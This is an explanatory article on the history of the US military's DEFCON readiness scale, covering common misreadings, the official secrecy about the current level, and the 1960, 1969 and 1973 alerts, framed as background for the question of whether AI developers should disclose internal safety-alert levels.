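# DEFCON Secrecy and Whether AI Developers Should Disclose Their Internal Safety-Alert Level

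## What does DEFCON measure, and what do people get wrong about it?

DEFCON, short for "defense readiness condition", is the US military's five-step scale of readiness for war. It runs from 5, the normal state in peacetime, down to 1, the maximum. The rough meaning of each step is public, but the military does not announce which step is in force. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, now make similar internal judgements, such as that a model may be too dangerous to release or that a training run has to stop. People disagree about whether developers should tell anyone outside the company, and how soon. A developer could publish its current level, publish it after a delay, or tell only a regulator. The US military has kept a level secret for more than sixty years, so it is an obvious case to learn from, as long as we are clear about what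 kind of information it keeps secret.

An alert level is a step on a fixed scale that indicates which precautions are in force now. DEFCON is a readiness level, a kind of alert level that describes what an organisation is prepared to do, not how likely or how bad a danger is. In the AI industry, a hazard rating is a developer's judgement of how dangerous a particular model's abilities could be, for example "High" or "Critical". A model's hazard rating could stay at "High" for a year while the company tightened its security one month and relaxed it the next. Much of the confusion about DEFCON comes from reading a readiness level as if it were a hazard rating.

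### Where the scale came from

Until 1959 the major US military commands used different sets of readiness conditions. NORAD, the joint US-Canadian air defence command, wrote in its official history for that year that these differences could have led to "great confusion and misinterpretation in an emergency". The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the senior officers of the US armed services, approved a uniform system on 25 August 1959, and it took effect on 1 November.

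In Smithsonian magazine's *Go To DEFCON 3*, James Chiles, who writes about technological accidents, traces DEFCON more specifically to communication mix-ups during a joint air-defence exercise called Top Hand. This is compatible with NORAD's account that a common standard had been under consideration since 1958, since the mix-ups may well have hurried it along.

DEFCON works by attaching preset instructions to each level, a principle slightly older than the scale. During the Middle East crisis of 1958, air defence regulations set alert requirements only for normal conditions. When NORAD wanted more interceptors standing by, it had to message each commander separately and specify how many aircraft it wanted and where. NORAD then wrote a new regulation that set a standard for every readiness condition, so the commander-in-chief needed only to declare a condition and each subordinate commander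 already had the instructions for it. The same regulation increased the everyday baseline to two interceptors on five-minute alert at every base, which NORAD expected to raise the total from about 97 to about 140.

An alert level is shorthand for a longer set of orders. It is useful only if everyone who receives it has the full instructions and uses the same numbering. As an integrated Canadian-US command, NORAD at first kept its own regulation, with different levels, and translated between the two systems. Its "Normal Readiness" corresponded to both DEFCON 5 and DEFCON 4, and its "Increased Readiness" was spread over DEFCON 3 and DEFCON 2.

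The Joint Chiefs defined the DEFCON levels in a memorandum, and The Aviationist's *A Brief History of the DEFCON System* (2025) quotes each definition. The exercise names for the levels also appear in NORAD's history.

| Level | Exercise name | The Joint Chiefs' description |
|---|---|---|
| DEFCON 5 | Fade Out | "a normal readiness posture which can be sustained indefinitely" |
| DEFCON 4 | Double Take | "increased intelligence watch", with continuing analysis of the area of tension |
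| DEFCON 3 | Round House | "certain portions of the assigned forces" go above normal readiness |
| DEFCON 2 | Fast Pace | a further increase, still "less than maximum readiness"; some deployments and civil measures may be necessary |
| DEFCON 1 | Cocked Pistol | "the highest state of preparedness to execute war plans" |

The exercise names exist so that nobody mistakes a drill for a real alert. A commander practising the highest level orders "Cocked Pistol" and doesn't say "DEFCON 1" on the air. *Encyclopedia of WW3*, a hobbyist compilation that cites Scott Sagan's book *The Limits of Safety* and a 1981 Joint Chiefs document, gives this explanation and fuller wording for each level. In its wording, forces at DEFCON 4 and DEFCON 3 must avoid any measure that could look provocative or reveal operational plans. If that is accurate, a level can restrain forces as well as raise their readiness.

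*DEFCON DEFense CONdition*, a reference page from the Federation of American Scientists, also lists two "emergency conditions" above DEFCON 1. They apply when an attack is under way or, for an air defence emergency, when one is probable or imminent. When either applies, other forces go to DEFCON 1 by definition.

Chiles's article describes the steps that a short DEFCON order set off for one missile crew, none of which required the crew to judge how likely war was. In October 1973 Bruce Blair, later a scholar of nuclear command, was a young officer in an underground missile launch centre in Montana. When word of DEFCON 3 came, Blair and a fellow officer verified the message with the other launch centres in the squadron and made sure the blast doors were closed. Then they took their launch keys and authentication cards out of the safes and laid them on the console. The keys stayed there through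 every change of shift until the alert ended, partly because, Blair said, an officer might forget the combination to the padlock.

### Who sets the level, and for whom

Formally, authority starts with the president. The emergency manual of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (1979) defines the "National Command Authorities" as the president and the secretary of defense, or their deputies and successors. Their orders pass through the Joint Chiefs to the commanders of the unified and specified commands. A unified command combines several services, usually for one region of the world. A specified command belonged to a single service. The most important specified command in the history of DEFCON was the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the Air Force's nuclear bombers and land-based missiles.

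The chain can move very fast, and it can work without the president. In the 1973 alert, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger's order to the Pentagon's command centre reached every unified and specified command in less than three minutes, according to the Pentagon periodical *Commanders Digest* (1974). The historians William Burr and Jeffrey Kimball write in *Nuclear Threats and Alerts* (2022) that President Nixon took no part in the decision because he was drunk, and that Henry Kissinger and the National Security Council made it.

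Commanders have some discretion over alert levels. Chiles counts at least a dozen alerts since 1959 that covered only a limited area, including some that commanders imposed on individual units. In January 1968, after North Korea captured the intelligence ship USS Pueblo, the commander of US forces in Korea considered going from DEFCON 4 to DEFCON 3 but decided against it.

Different commands can be at different levels at the same time because each level is an instruction to particular forces, and those forces have different jobs. A fight on the Korean border is a reason to move ammunition in Korea, but a poor reason to cancel leave at a submarine base in the Atlantic. Higher readiness also tires crews, stops training, and ties up aircraft that have to stand loaded on the runway. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962, SAC was at DEFCON 2 and most other US forces were at DEFCON 3,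 while nuclear forces in Europe were left out of the increase. The catalogue of alerts in *DEFCON Diaries* (Chiles, 2014) lists the US Navy in the western Pacific at DEFCON 3 for the whole of the Vietnam War, though that level did not apply to the United States as a whole.

### What people get wrong

The best-known mistake is to read the scale backwards, as if a higher number meant greater danger. People say that someone "went to DEFCON five" when they mean the person lost their temper, and a 1995 video game about armed conflict is titled *Defcon 5*. In the film *Olympus Has Fallen* (2013), attackers seize the White House and the government goes to DEFCON 4, which the film explains as being at war. DEFCON 4 was a routine level for much of the Cold War. The Joint Chiefs' wording calls for a closer intelligence watch, NORAD classed it as normal readiness, and Burr and Kimball describe it as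 the usual level at the time of the 1973 alert.

Several of the most prominent films that use DEFCON get the scale's direction right, though some screenwriters get it wrong, and Chiles says they often do. In *WarGames* (1983), where officers at NORAD take a computer's simulated attack for a real one, the level goes to 3, back to 4, to 3 again, then to 2 and finally to 1. In *A House of Dynamite* (2025), about a single missile of unknown origin heading for the United States, it goes to 4, then 2, then 1. Reversing the scale seems more common in everyday speech. It is an easy mistake to make because hurricane categories and earthquake magnitudes go up as things get worse. Even correct usage can confuse people, since "raising" the DEFCON means lowering the number.

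A DEFCON level does not necessarily apply to all US forces, though even films that get the order of the levels right can suggest that it does. Wall displays of the level did exist, and The Aviationist reproduces a 1972 photograph of one above the consoles in a missile warning centre. Chiles knows of only four worldwide increases, in 1960, 1962, 1973 and 2001, and none of them put all US forces on a higher alert than DEFCON 3. The common statement that "the United States went to DEFCON 2" over Cuba is true of Strategic Air Command, but not of all US forces.

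A more persistent mistake is to think the number measures danger, when it measures readiness. The Aviationist's article calls DEFCON "a ranking of perceived nuclear threat level" in its opening sentence, then quotes a memorandum in which every level is a "readiness posture". Danger and readiness do usually rise together. Commanders tend to raise readiness because something has frightened them, and FAS describes the levels as graduated to match situations of varying military severity. The distinction would matter little if the two always changed together.

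The DEFCON level does not always track the risk of nuclear war. In January 1991 US forces near Iraq went to DEFCON 2, and at least one ship to DEFCON 1, because the United States was about to begin Operation Desert Storm and wanted its forces ready. The popular reading of DEFCON 2 as one step from nuclear war would imply that the world was closer to nuclear war then than on September 11, 2001, when the level was 3. According to Blair, the military knew in 2001 that a worldwide DEFCON 3 was a poor fit for terrorists in hijacked airliners. The authorities used it because one of its precautions was securing the perimeters of US bases, and this was the quickest way to do that.

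The more worrying mismatch is danger without a change in DEFCON. Chiles singles out five Cold War episodes as particularly chilling, and the catalogue records no DEFCON change for three of them. The first was one night in November 1961, when a telephone technician's error cut the link that carried missile warnings to SAC, and SAC told bomber crews to prepare for take-off. The second was a false alert at NORAD's Cheyenne Mountain headquarters in November 1979. The third was the Soviet fear of a surprise attack during Able Archer, a NATO exercise in 1983. Chiles notes that several of the incidents that came closest to nuclear war took less than ten minutes, too fast for anyone to order a change. In *A House of Dynamite*, by contrast, the level changes three times during the flight of one missile. So a rise in DEFCON is some evidence that leaders are worried or planning something, but an unchanged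 DEFCON is very weak evidence that all is well.

The last error is to treat the "current DEFCON level" on some websites as official, when it is a private guess. In May 2025, The Aviationist told readers that the real level is secret and referred them to one such site, which put US forces at DEFCON 3 at the time. The article labeled the site as private and the number as an estimate, but someone who sees the number alone elsewhere doesn't get that warning.

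The number itself is also doubtful. It was based on the war in Ukraine and President Putin's order to put Russian nuclear forces on alert. These are facts about danger, and turning them into a DEFCON level means guessing how US commanders responded and then assuming that they all responded alike, so the estimate depends on both of the misreadings just described. An earlier private estimate, from January 2023, was also 3. If both were right and the level had not changed in between, US forces would have spent more than two years at a level they are known to have reached worldwide only four times, for days or weeks each time. That is hard to believe of the whole military, though it is possible for one fleet or region, as the Navy's long stay at DEFCON 3 during Vietnam shows. Such sites survive because outsiders cannot check their estimates.

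### How far secrecy is to blame

In January 1991 the captain of the battleship USS Wisconsin, David Bill, announced over the loudspeaker that the ship was at DEFCON 2. For most of the sailors this was the first news of Desert Storm. Robert Ruby, a newspaper reporter on board, saw one officer grab a spy novel to find out what the alert meant. Chiles retells the story as a mild embarrassment, and it involves only one officer on one ship. Still, it shows that knowing the current alert level is different from knowing what the level means, though the two are easy to confuse.

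Secrecy about the current level cannot explain that kind of ignorance or why people reverse the scale. The direction of the numbers has been public for decades. *WarGames* had it right in 1983, and *Olympus Has Fallen* got it wrong thirty years later, although the military had not become more secretive about it.

The definitions have not been completely public, though. When NORAD reviewed its old histories for release after a request in October 2006, it withheld two pages of the 1958 volume because they described readiness conditions "still valid today". It has since released those pages in part. The released copy of the Joint Chiefs' 1979 manual omits a section on the alert system that is listed in its table of contents. Burr (2009) complained that Pentagon reviewers were treating decades-old papers, some of them on the 1973 war, as though they contained current secrets. *Alerts, Crises,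 and DEFCONs* (2021), from the National Security Archive at George Washington University, later presented declassified records on the creation of the system, many of them new to the public. The military has guarded the details longest, such as which procedures go with which condition, but knowing them would not have helped a screenwriter who didn't know that DEFCON 1 is more severe than DEFCON 5.

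A weaker case against secrecy holds up. People learn hurricane categories because forecasters repeat them every summer, and the public would probably learn which way the DEFCON scale runs if the news reported the level each week. They might also learn that levels differ between commands, if the reports listed each command separately. Most people now hear the word only in films and from colleagues who are exaggerating. The officer with the spy novel may have learned it in much the same way.

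Private estimates of the DEFCON level exist because the military keeps the real level secret. An official figure would make them unnecessary, or at least give readers something to compare them with. The military accepts the guesswork as a consequence of its secrecy.

Secrecy was not originally part of DEFCON's design. In October 1959, a month before the scale took effect, a US-Canadian agreement came into force on raising NORAD's readiness in times of international tension. When the two governments agreed to an increase, they would also agree on whether to announce it publicly and in what words.

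## Why does the US military not announce the current DEFCON level?

By 2022, the Defense Department treated silence about the DEFCON level as standing policy, regardless of what the 1959 agreement allowed. But the White House broke that silence within about a day.

### What officials have said

On 27 February 2022, three days after the invasion of Ukraine began, President Putin announced that Russian nuclear forces were going on high alert. A senior US defence official briefed reporters by telephone that morning. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the official declined, as a matter of policy, to discuss the specifics of the US nuclear posture or whether it would change in response. The magazine's report doesn't mention DEFCON or give a reason for the policy, though people now retell the briefing, fairly enough, as an official confirming that the government will not reveal the DEFCON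 level. The official did discuss the Russian alert, and Vergun (2022), in *Russian strategic forces reportedly on high alert as fighting in Ukraine intensifies*, written for the US defence department's news service, quoted the official as having "no reason to doubt" that the Russian order was real.

On Monday the White House answered the question that the Pentagon had refused to answer on Sunday. Psaki told reporters that "we see no reason to change our own alert levels" and later that "we have not changed our own posture" (White House, *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Jen Psaki, February 28, 2022*, 2022). Stoddart (2022), in *'No reason' to change US nuclear alert level amid Putin's threat*, reported for ABC News that the Pentagon took the same position that day. Neither the White House nor the Pentagon gave a number, but both disclosed that it had not changed.

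The written rules do little to explain the secrecy. The Defense Department has a manual for writing classification guides, which list what to keep secret in a given field. The Federation of American Scientists' *Pentagon Manual Urges Precision in Classifying Information* describes the 2013 edition. The manual's basic test is whether disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause "identifiable or describable damage to the national security", and it tells officials to identify precisely which information must stay secret for an operation to succeed. No guide specific to DEFCON appears to be public, so outsiders cannot tell what damage the department has in mind. The Federation also doubts that the department follows the manual in practice. The manual advises against classifying most intelligence budget figures, for example, but the department classifies them by default.

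Many popular accounts give a reason for the secrecy. *DEFCON Levels*, a page on the commercial site Veteran.com, says officials withhold the level "to prevent panic among U.S. citizens". The page cites no source for this, and no official source appears to support it. The Aviationist attributes the secrecy to "security reasons", which is vaguer and also unsourced. That explanation is at least compatible with the classification rules, which are based on damage to national security and have no category for public panic.

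### What the secrecy could protect

Everything beyond this is inference, though some of it rests on good documents.

Each DEFCON level comes with preset instructions, so an opponent who knew the current level could predict a lot of what US forces were about to do. According to Chiles in Air & Space Magazine's *These are the steps to follow right before you hear “Incoming!”*, the order for DEFCON 3 on September 11, 2001 restricted the movements of the president and vice president, shut the blast doors at Cheyenne Mountain and put bomber and missile bases on short notice. An opponent who had listed those measures could expect most of them at the next DEFCON 3 alert if the level were announced.

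An announcement would also let an opponent with satellites measure how long US bombers took to load and disperse after each public change, and so estimate how quick a surprise attack would have to be. Historians at Strategic Air Command (SAC) recorded this kind of information in *Chronology Middle East Crisis* (1973). They logged the Joint Chiefs' declaration at 04:30 Greenwich time, SAC's alert to its units twelve minutes later, and then the movements of crews, warhead maintenance teams and generals assigned to emergency duty in the air.

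Even an unchanged level could help an enemy. A government secretly preparing an attack would want to know whether the Americans had noticed, and a public DEFCON still at its normal setting would suggest that they hadn't.

This argument is strongest for what satellites cannot see, such as the president's movements or what American officials suspect. It is weaker for the forces themselves, since a capable opponent watches those anyway. American leaders have sometimes relied on being watched. The Air Force, for example, wanted communist governments to notice its readiness measures without drawing the American public's attention. An Air Force memo in the National Security Archive, which takes the 1958 crises over Lebanon and Taiwan as its precedents, recommended measures that would not cause "undue public notice". The same passage describes readiness as "a clear warning" to the Soviet Union and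 China.

The worldwide alert of October 1969, which the Joint Chiefs called a "Readiness Test", is the clearest case of choosing who receives a signal. President Nixon ordered it in secret. In a plan held by the National Security Archive, the Joint Chiefs told Strategic Air Command (SAC) to stop all training flights from 13 October and put as many bombers as possible back on alert. They told other commands to reach the highest combat readiness "consistent with no change in DEFCON". These measures were to continue until US intelligence showed that the Soviets had noticed them. Later that month, SAC flew nuclear-armed bombers over northern Alaska for eighteen hours at a stretch. Burr and Kimball write that US leaders wanted to jar the Soviets without alarming them, so that they would press North Vietnam to make concessions.

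Leaving DEFCON unchanged was probably part of keeping the 1969 alert quiet, since a change would have gone out to many commands under a name that reporters knew. But the Federation of American Scientists' *Purpose of 1969 Nuclear Alert Remains a Mystery* quotes the State Department's official history, whose editors found "no definitive explanation" in the records for why the forces went on alert. The episode also gives little support for private signals, which are easy to misread when they come without an explanation. The Soviets did not help over Vietnam, and Burr and Kimball suggest that Moscow may have found the alert pointless or not credible, as there was no crisis between the two countries at the time. Sagan and Suri (2003), in *The Madman Nuclear Alert*, judged it both ineffective and dangerous, "the worst of all worlds".

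Not announcing the DEFCON level lets leaders either hide their plans from an opponent or send that opponent a message, because they can decide case by case how visible to make their bombers.

Publicity might also push the other side into a matching alert. Once a government announces that its nuclear forces are on higher alert, its rival's generals and newspapers will ask how their own side is responding, and doing nothing may look weak. Putin's announcement put President Biden in this position, and *Does Putin's alert change risk of nuclear war?* (Burns, 2022) listed raising the US alert level among his choices. Hans Kristensen, a nuclear analyst, told Straight Arrow News that the United States might feel compelled to respond in kind, but he was talking about real moves, such as Russia arming its bombers or sending more missile submarines to sea.

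The record suggests that this pressure to respond is real but that governments can resist it. In 1962 the Soviets raised their nuclear alert levels, though not as high as the Americans, and they faced a blockade of Cuba as well as an alert. In 1973 the Soviets were disconcerted but did not react, according to Burr and Kimball. In 2022 the United States declined to match Russia's alert, and Psaki told reporters that rhetoric like Putin's "adds to the risk of miscalculation". A public alert therefore does not force a reply, but it makes restraint more awkward at a time when an accident or a misunderstanding on either side could do enormous harm.

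The last inferred reason is domestic politics, which is easy to confuse with preventing panic. Leaders may fear that public alarm will limit their options, either by creating demands for action or by provoking too much opposition to a planned one. The Air Force memo recommended a posture that would give the president "maximum flexibility". Burr and Kimball write that Nixon dropped a plan to escalate the Vietnam War in October 1969 because it risked upheaval at home, and that he ordered the secret alert that same month. When news of the 1973 alert got out, critics connected it to Watergate, and the result was a political row rather than panic. This reason is also the least comfortable to defend in a democracy, because leaders may be avoiding scrutiny they ought to face.

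### Why the silence has to be constant

All these reasons fail if officials keep quiet only when they have something to hide. Suppose the level is above normal 5% of the time, and that officials never comment when it is. At other times they are usually happy to confirm that nothing has changed, and refuse to comment on only 2% of occasions. (These numbers are invented.) Silence then happens in two ways. Either the level is raised, which accounts for 0.05 of all occasions, or it is normal and officials happen to be tight-lipped, which accounts for 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.019. The chance that the level is raised, given that officials are silent, is

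0.05 / (0.05 + 0.019) ≈ 0.72.

A reporter who hears "no comment" should go from thinking a raised level unlikely, at 5%, to thinking it probable, at 72%. Officials have given away most of the secret by refusing to discuss it. The estimate falls as they refuse more often at normal times:

| How often officials stay silent at a normal level | Chance that the level is raised, given silence |
|---|---|
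| 2% | 72% |
| 20% | 21% |
| 50% | 10% |
| 100% | 5% |

The last row is the only one in which the reporter learns nothing, because the estimate stays at 5%, where it was before anyone asked. Staying silent half the time still doubles that estimate.

Reporters mostly ask during a crisis, which makes the problem worse. If an observer already puts the chance of a raised level at 30% because of the news, a refusal from officials with the 2% habit increases that estimate to about 96%. If officials always refuse, the observer can still read the news and count bombers, but the refusal itself adds no information.

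Keeping the level secret means officials must give up true and useful reassurance, which they will most want to offer when people are frightened, as they were in February 2022. Connolly (2022), writing for Catholic Online, noted rumours on Twitter that the United States had gone to DEFCON 2 to match Russia. "No comment" would have done nothing to stop them. Psaki's answer could calm people at home and show Moscow that Washington was not responding in kind, which is a decent argument for giving it. But it set a precedent. The next time Russia announces an alert and a press secretary declines to say whether US levels have changed, reporters will remember that in 2022 the White House was willing to say they had not.

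The reassurance may not have lasted, either. The White House said at the time that Putin's order had not led to a change, but the private estimate that The Aviationist cited in 2025 was still based partly on that order.

### A secret that everyone knew

The strongest evidence against the secrecy is how the Air Force treated a 35-year-old alert. The National Security Archive, a research organisation that campaigns for the release of government records, asked for SAC's chronology of the 1973 crisis. The Air Force released it with every reference to DEFCON 3 removed. The Archive appealed and pointed to earlier disclosures of the same fact. In June 2009 the Air Force said in its final answer that disclosure would cause "serious damage to the national security". That phrase is the legal standard for classifying something as Secret, the middle of the three US classification levels.

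Burr (2009) showed that the DEFCON 3 alert was already public. The press had reported it within a day, and The New York Times had explained the five conditions to its readers. Defense Department reviewers had released cables from the chairman of the Joint Chiefs that plainly referred to DEFCON 3. The State Department had released a telephone conversation in which Kissinger discussed the alert with the British ambassador. The Air Force had also declassified a detailed account of a more serious alert, when SAC was at DEFCON 2 during the Cuban crisis.

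The deletions in the SAC chronology are odd because the Air Force released much of what its forces did but withheld the name of the alert level at which they did it. On the released page, the Joint Chiefs "declared worldwide" something, with no exceptions, but the name of what they declared is deleted. A few entries later, the American response to the Soviets is described as including a "signal of elevation in force readiness". Many of the actions that followed are also listed, with times.

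Reviewers can end up applying a rule about current DEFCON levels to old ones without anyone deciding that they should. A reviewer whose guideline makes DEFCON status secret, with no end date, will cross it out wherever it appears. Releasing too much could end a reviewer's career, while withholding too much usually only irritates a historian. Burr accepts that reviewers cannot know everything their predecessors released, but in this case the appeal had told them. DEFCON was one of several examples. In 2008 the Defense Department cut the contents from a 1969 memorandum on nuclear strategy that had been public since 1989. Burr proposes a separate, looser standard for records at least 25 years old.

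The Air Force had a better defence than the one it offered. Selective silence can reveal past alerts as well as present ones. If officials confirm the old alerts that everybody knows about but refuse to discuss some other week in 1975, they hint that something happened that week. Some alerts have been secret long enough for this to matter, and the one in 1969 stayed out of public view for decades. A reviewer who never confirms any level gives no such hints. A blanket rule also means junior officials don't have to judge which old procedures are still in use, and NORAD's reviewers did find some that were.

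This defence is persuasive for last month's level but fails for the 1973 alert, because other government offices had already confirmed it and another refusal could not make it secret again. The silence also does not have to be permanent. If every level became public after 25 years, whatever it had been, an observer could infer nothing from the timing of a release.

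## Who found out when the alert level was raised?

Refusing to discuss the DEFCON level achieves little if the news gets out some other way. In 1960 and 1973 American leaders wanted to keep an alert from the public and failed within hours. In 1969 they succeeded, but the alert was meant to get Moscow's attention and may have failed to do so. In 1962, 1976 and 2001 the crisis itself was public, so there was less to hide.

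### Quiet alerts that made the news

The United States first used DEFCON about six months after the scale took effect. On 1 May 1960 an American U-2 spy plane came down in the Soviet Union, and two weeks later the leaders of both countries were in Paris for a summit. By the night of Sunday 15 May the Americans knew that Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, was about to wreck it. Defense Secretary Thomas Gates, also in Paris, ordered an alert at about midnight. He later told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that he had ordered a "quiet increase in command readiness", "without public notice, if possible" (*Hearing Regarding Summit Conference of May, 1960 and Incidents Relating Thereto*, 1960). President Eisenhower and the secretary of state knew in advance.

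Gates described the alert as a modest precaution. With the president and two senior cabinet members abroad, he wanted to check that orders could still reach the commanders. He did not intend to recall anyone from leave or move any forces. Burr and Kimball describe a change from DEFCON 4 to DEFCON 3 and write that officials feared a Soviet move against the United States or its allies. Gates told the senators that he had not expected a surprise attack, though he agreed that Pearl Harbor had been on his mind. He was answering critics at the time, so he had a reason to play the alert down.

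The secret lasted less than a day. *U.S. Combat Alert* (1960), a wire report from Washington printed in the New Zealand newspaper the Press, arrived at 1.30 a.m. local time on 17 May, between fourteen and fifteen hours after Gates gave the order. By then the alert was over. A Defense Department spokesman called it a "communications readiness alert" and said the public should never have noticed it, but word had "spread widely" and some civilians were nervous.

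Gates's testimony suggests one way the news could have spread. He gave the order to the Joint Chiefs, who passed it to the commands, and some commands did more than he had expected. In one or two places, they called in off-duty pilots to put about two more aircraft on alert. This was a tiny change for a worldwide military, but it meant disturbing people at home.

The government's explanation came out on 2 June, eighteen days after the order, when censors cleared Gates's testimony for release. The Press, in *Russia Will Not Risk War* (1960), reported that Gates thought the alert "prudent" and would do the same again. His prepared statement referred to moving a "condition of alert up or down the scale" but did not mention DEFCON. Gates, the defense secretary, had asked for the first alert to be carried out without public notice, but he now disclosed that a similar one had begun the night before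 and would last several days, and the newspapers printed this. He called the second alert a communications exercise, which made it easier to talk about.

Thirteen years later Henry Kissinger, then secretary of state and national security adviser, had the same hope for a much larger alert. Israel had surrounded an Egyptian army despite a ceasefire. At 9:35 p.m. on 24 October 1973, the Soviet ambassador read Kissinger a letter in which Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, warned that the Soviet Union might have to act alone to enforce the ceasefire. Seven officials met at the White House about an hour later, and at 11:41 p.m. Admiral Thomas Moorer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, sent out the order for DEFCON 3.

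The Department of Defense's history, *The 1973 Arab-Israeli War*, draws on Defense Secretary James Schlesinger's memories of that meeting. Kissinger wanted to keep the alert quiet, presumably from the American public, since the Soviets were meant to notice it. He asked Moorer whether the military could do it discreetly, and Moorer said it could. Schlesinger looked at Moorer "in amazement". He later said it was absurd to think they could put "a couple of million people on higher alert status" in secret. Many of the air defence forces were reservists, whose families would be there when they were called up by phone.

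Schlesinger was right. SAC readied a strike force of more than a thousand aircraft, and the military cancelled leave and training. The group at the White House also recalled 75 B-52 bombers from Guam, sent two more aircraft carriers towards the eastern Mediterranean and told the 82nd Airborne Division to prepare for deployment. According to the National Security Archive, 99.5 percent of American intercontinental missiles were on high alert, though most would have been on any ordinary night. Ed MacNeil, a bomber pilot in New Hampshire, got a phone call at 1:30 a.m., less than two hours after Moorer's order, according to Chiles's article in Smithsonian magazine.

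After about three hours' sleep, Kissinger learned from the radio the next morning that most of the details were public. Nixon's chief of staff told the president about the night's events that same morning, so some radio listeners may have known before the president did. Schlesinger remembered the chief of staff relaying Nixon's approval during the meeting, but the Pentagon's historians attribute this to either a ruse or a faulty memory. Reporters could see signs of the alert at military bases without a White House source. Burr cites newspaper stories from the following day, including one in The New York Times about unusual activity at military installations in the area and one in The Washington Post about soldiers at Fort Meade, near Washington.

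Kissinger probably had little idea how much he was trying to hide. Blair, the former missile officer, told Chiles that Kissinger "had no clue" which operations DEFCON 3 set off. But Kissinger had just seen another attempt at secrecy fail. Ten days earlier, American transport planes were supposed to land in Israel at night and leave before dawn, so that nobody would see the United States supplying one side. Crosswinds in the Azores delayed them, and they arrived on Sunday morning to cheering crowds.

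Most of America's allies heard nothing in advance. According to the Department of Defense history, Britain was the only ally the Americans consulted beforehand. Even Britain may not have been consulted before the order, because the record Burr posted of a call to the British ambassador is timed at 1:03 a.m., more than an hour after it. The other NATO governments were furious.

The Soviets noticed the alert immediately, so keeping it off the radio would have hidden it only from Americans and their allies. Brezhnev's threat to intervene had been a bluff. Some of his colleagues wanted to mobilise, but he refused and said of Nixon, "Let him cool down and explain the nuclear alert first."

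### The search for a motive

Both leaks left people asking why the government had gone on alert. In 1960 the Press reported that "mystery" surrounded the exercise, and Gates complained to the senators about speculation. In 1973 the suspicion was much more specific. Four days before the alert, Nixon had fired the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal, and Democrats in Congress were calling for impeachment. At Kissinger's press conference on 25 October, reporters suggested that the government had called the alert to distract the country. Kissinger was outraged that anyone could think the United States would "alert its forces for domestic reasons".

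Kissinger and Schlesinger had made this suspicion hard to answer by not mentioning Brezhnev's letter, the main reason for the alert. They did not want to restart the crisis by blaming him. On the morning of 26 October Schlesinger spoke of "certain ambiguous developments" and told reporters that the two countries had been "very far away from a confrontation". That afternoon Nixon contradicted him, calling it the most difficult crisis since Cuba. Nixon also confirmed that there had been a letter and claimed to have ordered the alert himself. Kissinger complained privately that the president had "really made a mess with the Russians".

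The Watergate theory was wrong about the main motive. Officials ordered the alert in response to a real letter, and they were afraid to wake the president, which is hard to reconcile with a publicity stunt on his behalf. But Watergate did affect their thinking. Kissinger and Schlesinger believed that Moscow was taking advantage of a crippled president, and they wanted to show that the government could still act. They were wrong about Moscow, since the Soviet leaders barely understood the scandal.

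Brezhnev also wondered whether the situation in the United States had strained Nixon's nerves, which might explain the alert. That reading happened to make him more patient, but a different Soviet leader might have decided that an unstable president was about to attack.

Concern about appearances also kept forces on alert a little longer, because people who are watching the alert level read meaning into lowering it as well as raising it. On 25 October Schlesinger asked whether to lower the level. Kissinger wanted to wait until midnight because he thought that relaxing straight after the United Nations voted for a new ceasefire would make the alert look like a "pressure play". The worldwide alert ended on 26 October, but the fleet in the Mediterranean stayed at DEFCON 3 until mid-November.

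### An alert for Moscow only

The planners of the secret alert of October 1969 tried to make the Soviets notice it while hiding it from Americans. Their papers survive as the Department of Defense's *Test of U.S. Military Readiness* (1969). Defense Secretary Melvin Laird promised Nixon actions "discernible to the Soviets, but not threatening". Strategic Air Command (SAC) would start two days before the other commands, so that the Soviets would see American readiness building up. The Sixth Fleet, in the Mediterranean, would cut its radio transmissions to suggest that something unusual was happening.

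The planners would make no announcement to the American public. If reporters asked, spokesmen would reply that the military was "merely testing current readiness posture". The planners also drafted a backup press release about "operational and logistical exercises". They chose measures that required no extra money or agreement from allies, which also limited how many people had to know.

The alert stayed quiet at home, although it was a large operation that lasted about two weeks. Burr and Kimball's book describes bombers, aircraft carriers and missile submarines taking part, with operations in the Atlantic, the Pacific and the Sea of Japan. The Los Angeles Times article *Nixon Ordered Secret Nuclear Alert Amid Vietnam War* credited the small circle of advisers with preventing leaks. The National Security Archive published declassified documents about the alert in December 2002, 33 years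 later.

Large numbers of people can therefore take part in an alert without giving it away. The most likely explanation is that most of them did not know there was a secret. Bomber crews could see that training flights had stopped, and sailors could tell that the radios were quiet, but their DEFCON had not changed. Even the senior commanders knew only that "higher authority" wanted a test. By contrast, Steve Winkle, a B-52 navigator on Guam in 1973, thought the alarm was another exercise until an officer told the crews in a briefing room that SAC was in DEFCON 3. The room went silent, and everyone in it now had news they could pass on.

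The 1969 alert had no visible effect in Moscow. The Federation of American Scientists quotes a CIA memorandum of 27 October that found "no reflection of acute concern by the Soviets", and no trace of the alert in Soviet or Chinese news media or diplomacy. The Soviet ambassador gave no sign of knowing about it when he met an American official a few days later. The Los Angeles Times suggested that the Soviets may not have cared, may not have had the influence over North Vietnam that Nixon imagined, or may not have noticed. The lack of a visible reaction is weak evidence that they missed the alert, because Brezhnev noticed the 1973 alert and chose to ignore it.

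Even an attentive Soviet analyst would have struggled to work out what Nixon wanted. General Earle Wheeler, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, wrote to Laird on 6 November that it was difficult to measure success when "the objectives of the test are unknown". The State Department's historians list deterring a Soviet nuclear strike on China as a second possible aim, besides getting Soviet help over Vietnam. The two aims required different responses from Moscow, and grounded training flights didn't show which one Nixon had in mind. Sagan and Suri worry that new nuclear states may try similar signals for their own political ends.

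### When the crisis was already public

In October 1962 the public could tell that something was wrong without a leak, because President Kennedy had gone on television to talk about the missiles in Cuba. SAC went to DEFCON 3 on 22 October and then to DEFCON 2. FAS dates the move to DEFCON 2 to the 23rd, but the 24th looks more likely because the two White House papers that Burr and Kimball cite on the subject both have that date. SAC returned to DEFCON 3 on 15 November, after about three weeks at DEFCON 2.

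In a well-known story, SAC's commander, General Thomas Power, deliberately revealed the alert. According to the history blog JFK+50, in *SAC Orders Alert to DEFCON-2* (2015), Power broadcast an alert message on "non-scrambled, open radio channels". A blog is weak evidence, and this one mentions the broadcast in addition to the DEFCON order, so Power may have sent the order another way. It is unclear whether he had permission. If the story is true, the Soviets could have heard the message. Their own alert does not show that they did, because it was also a response to the blockade.

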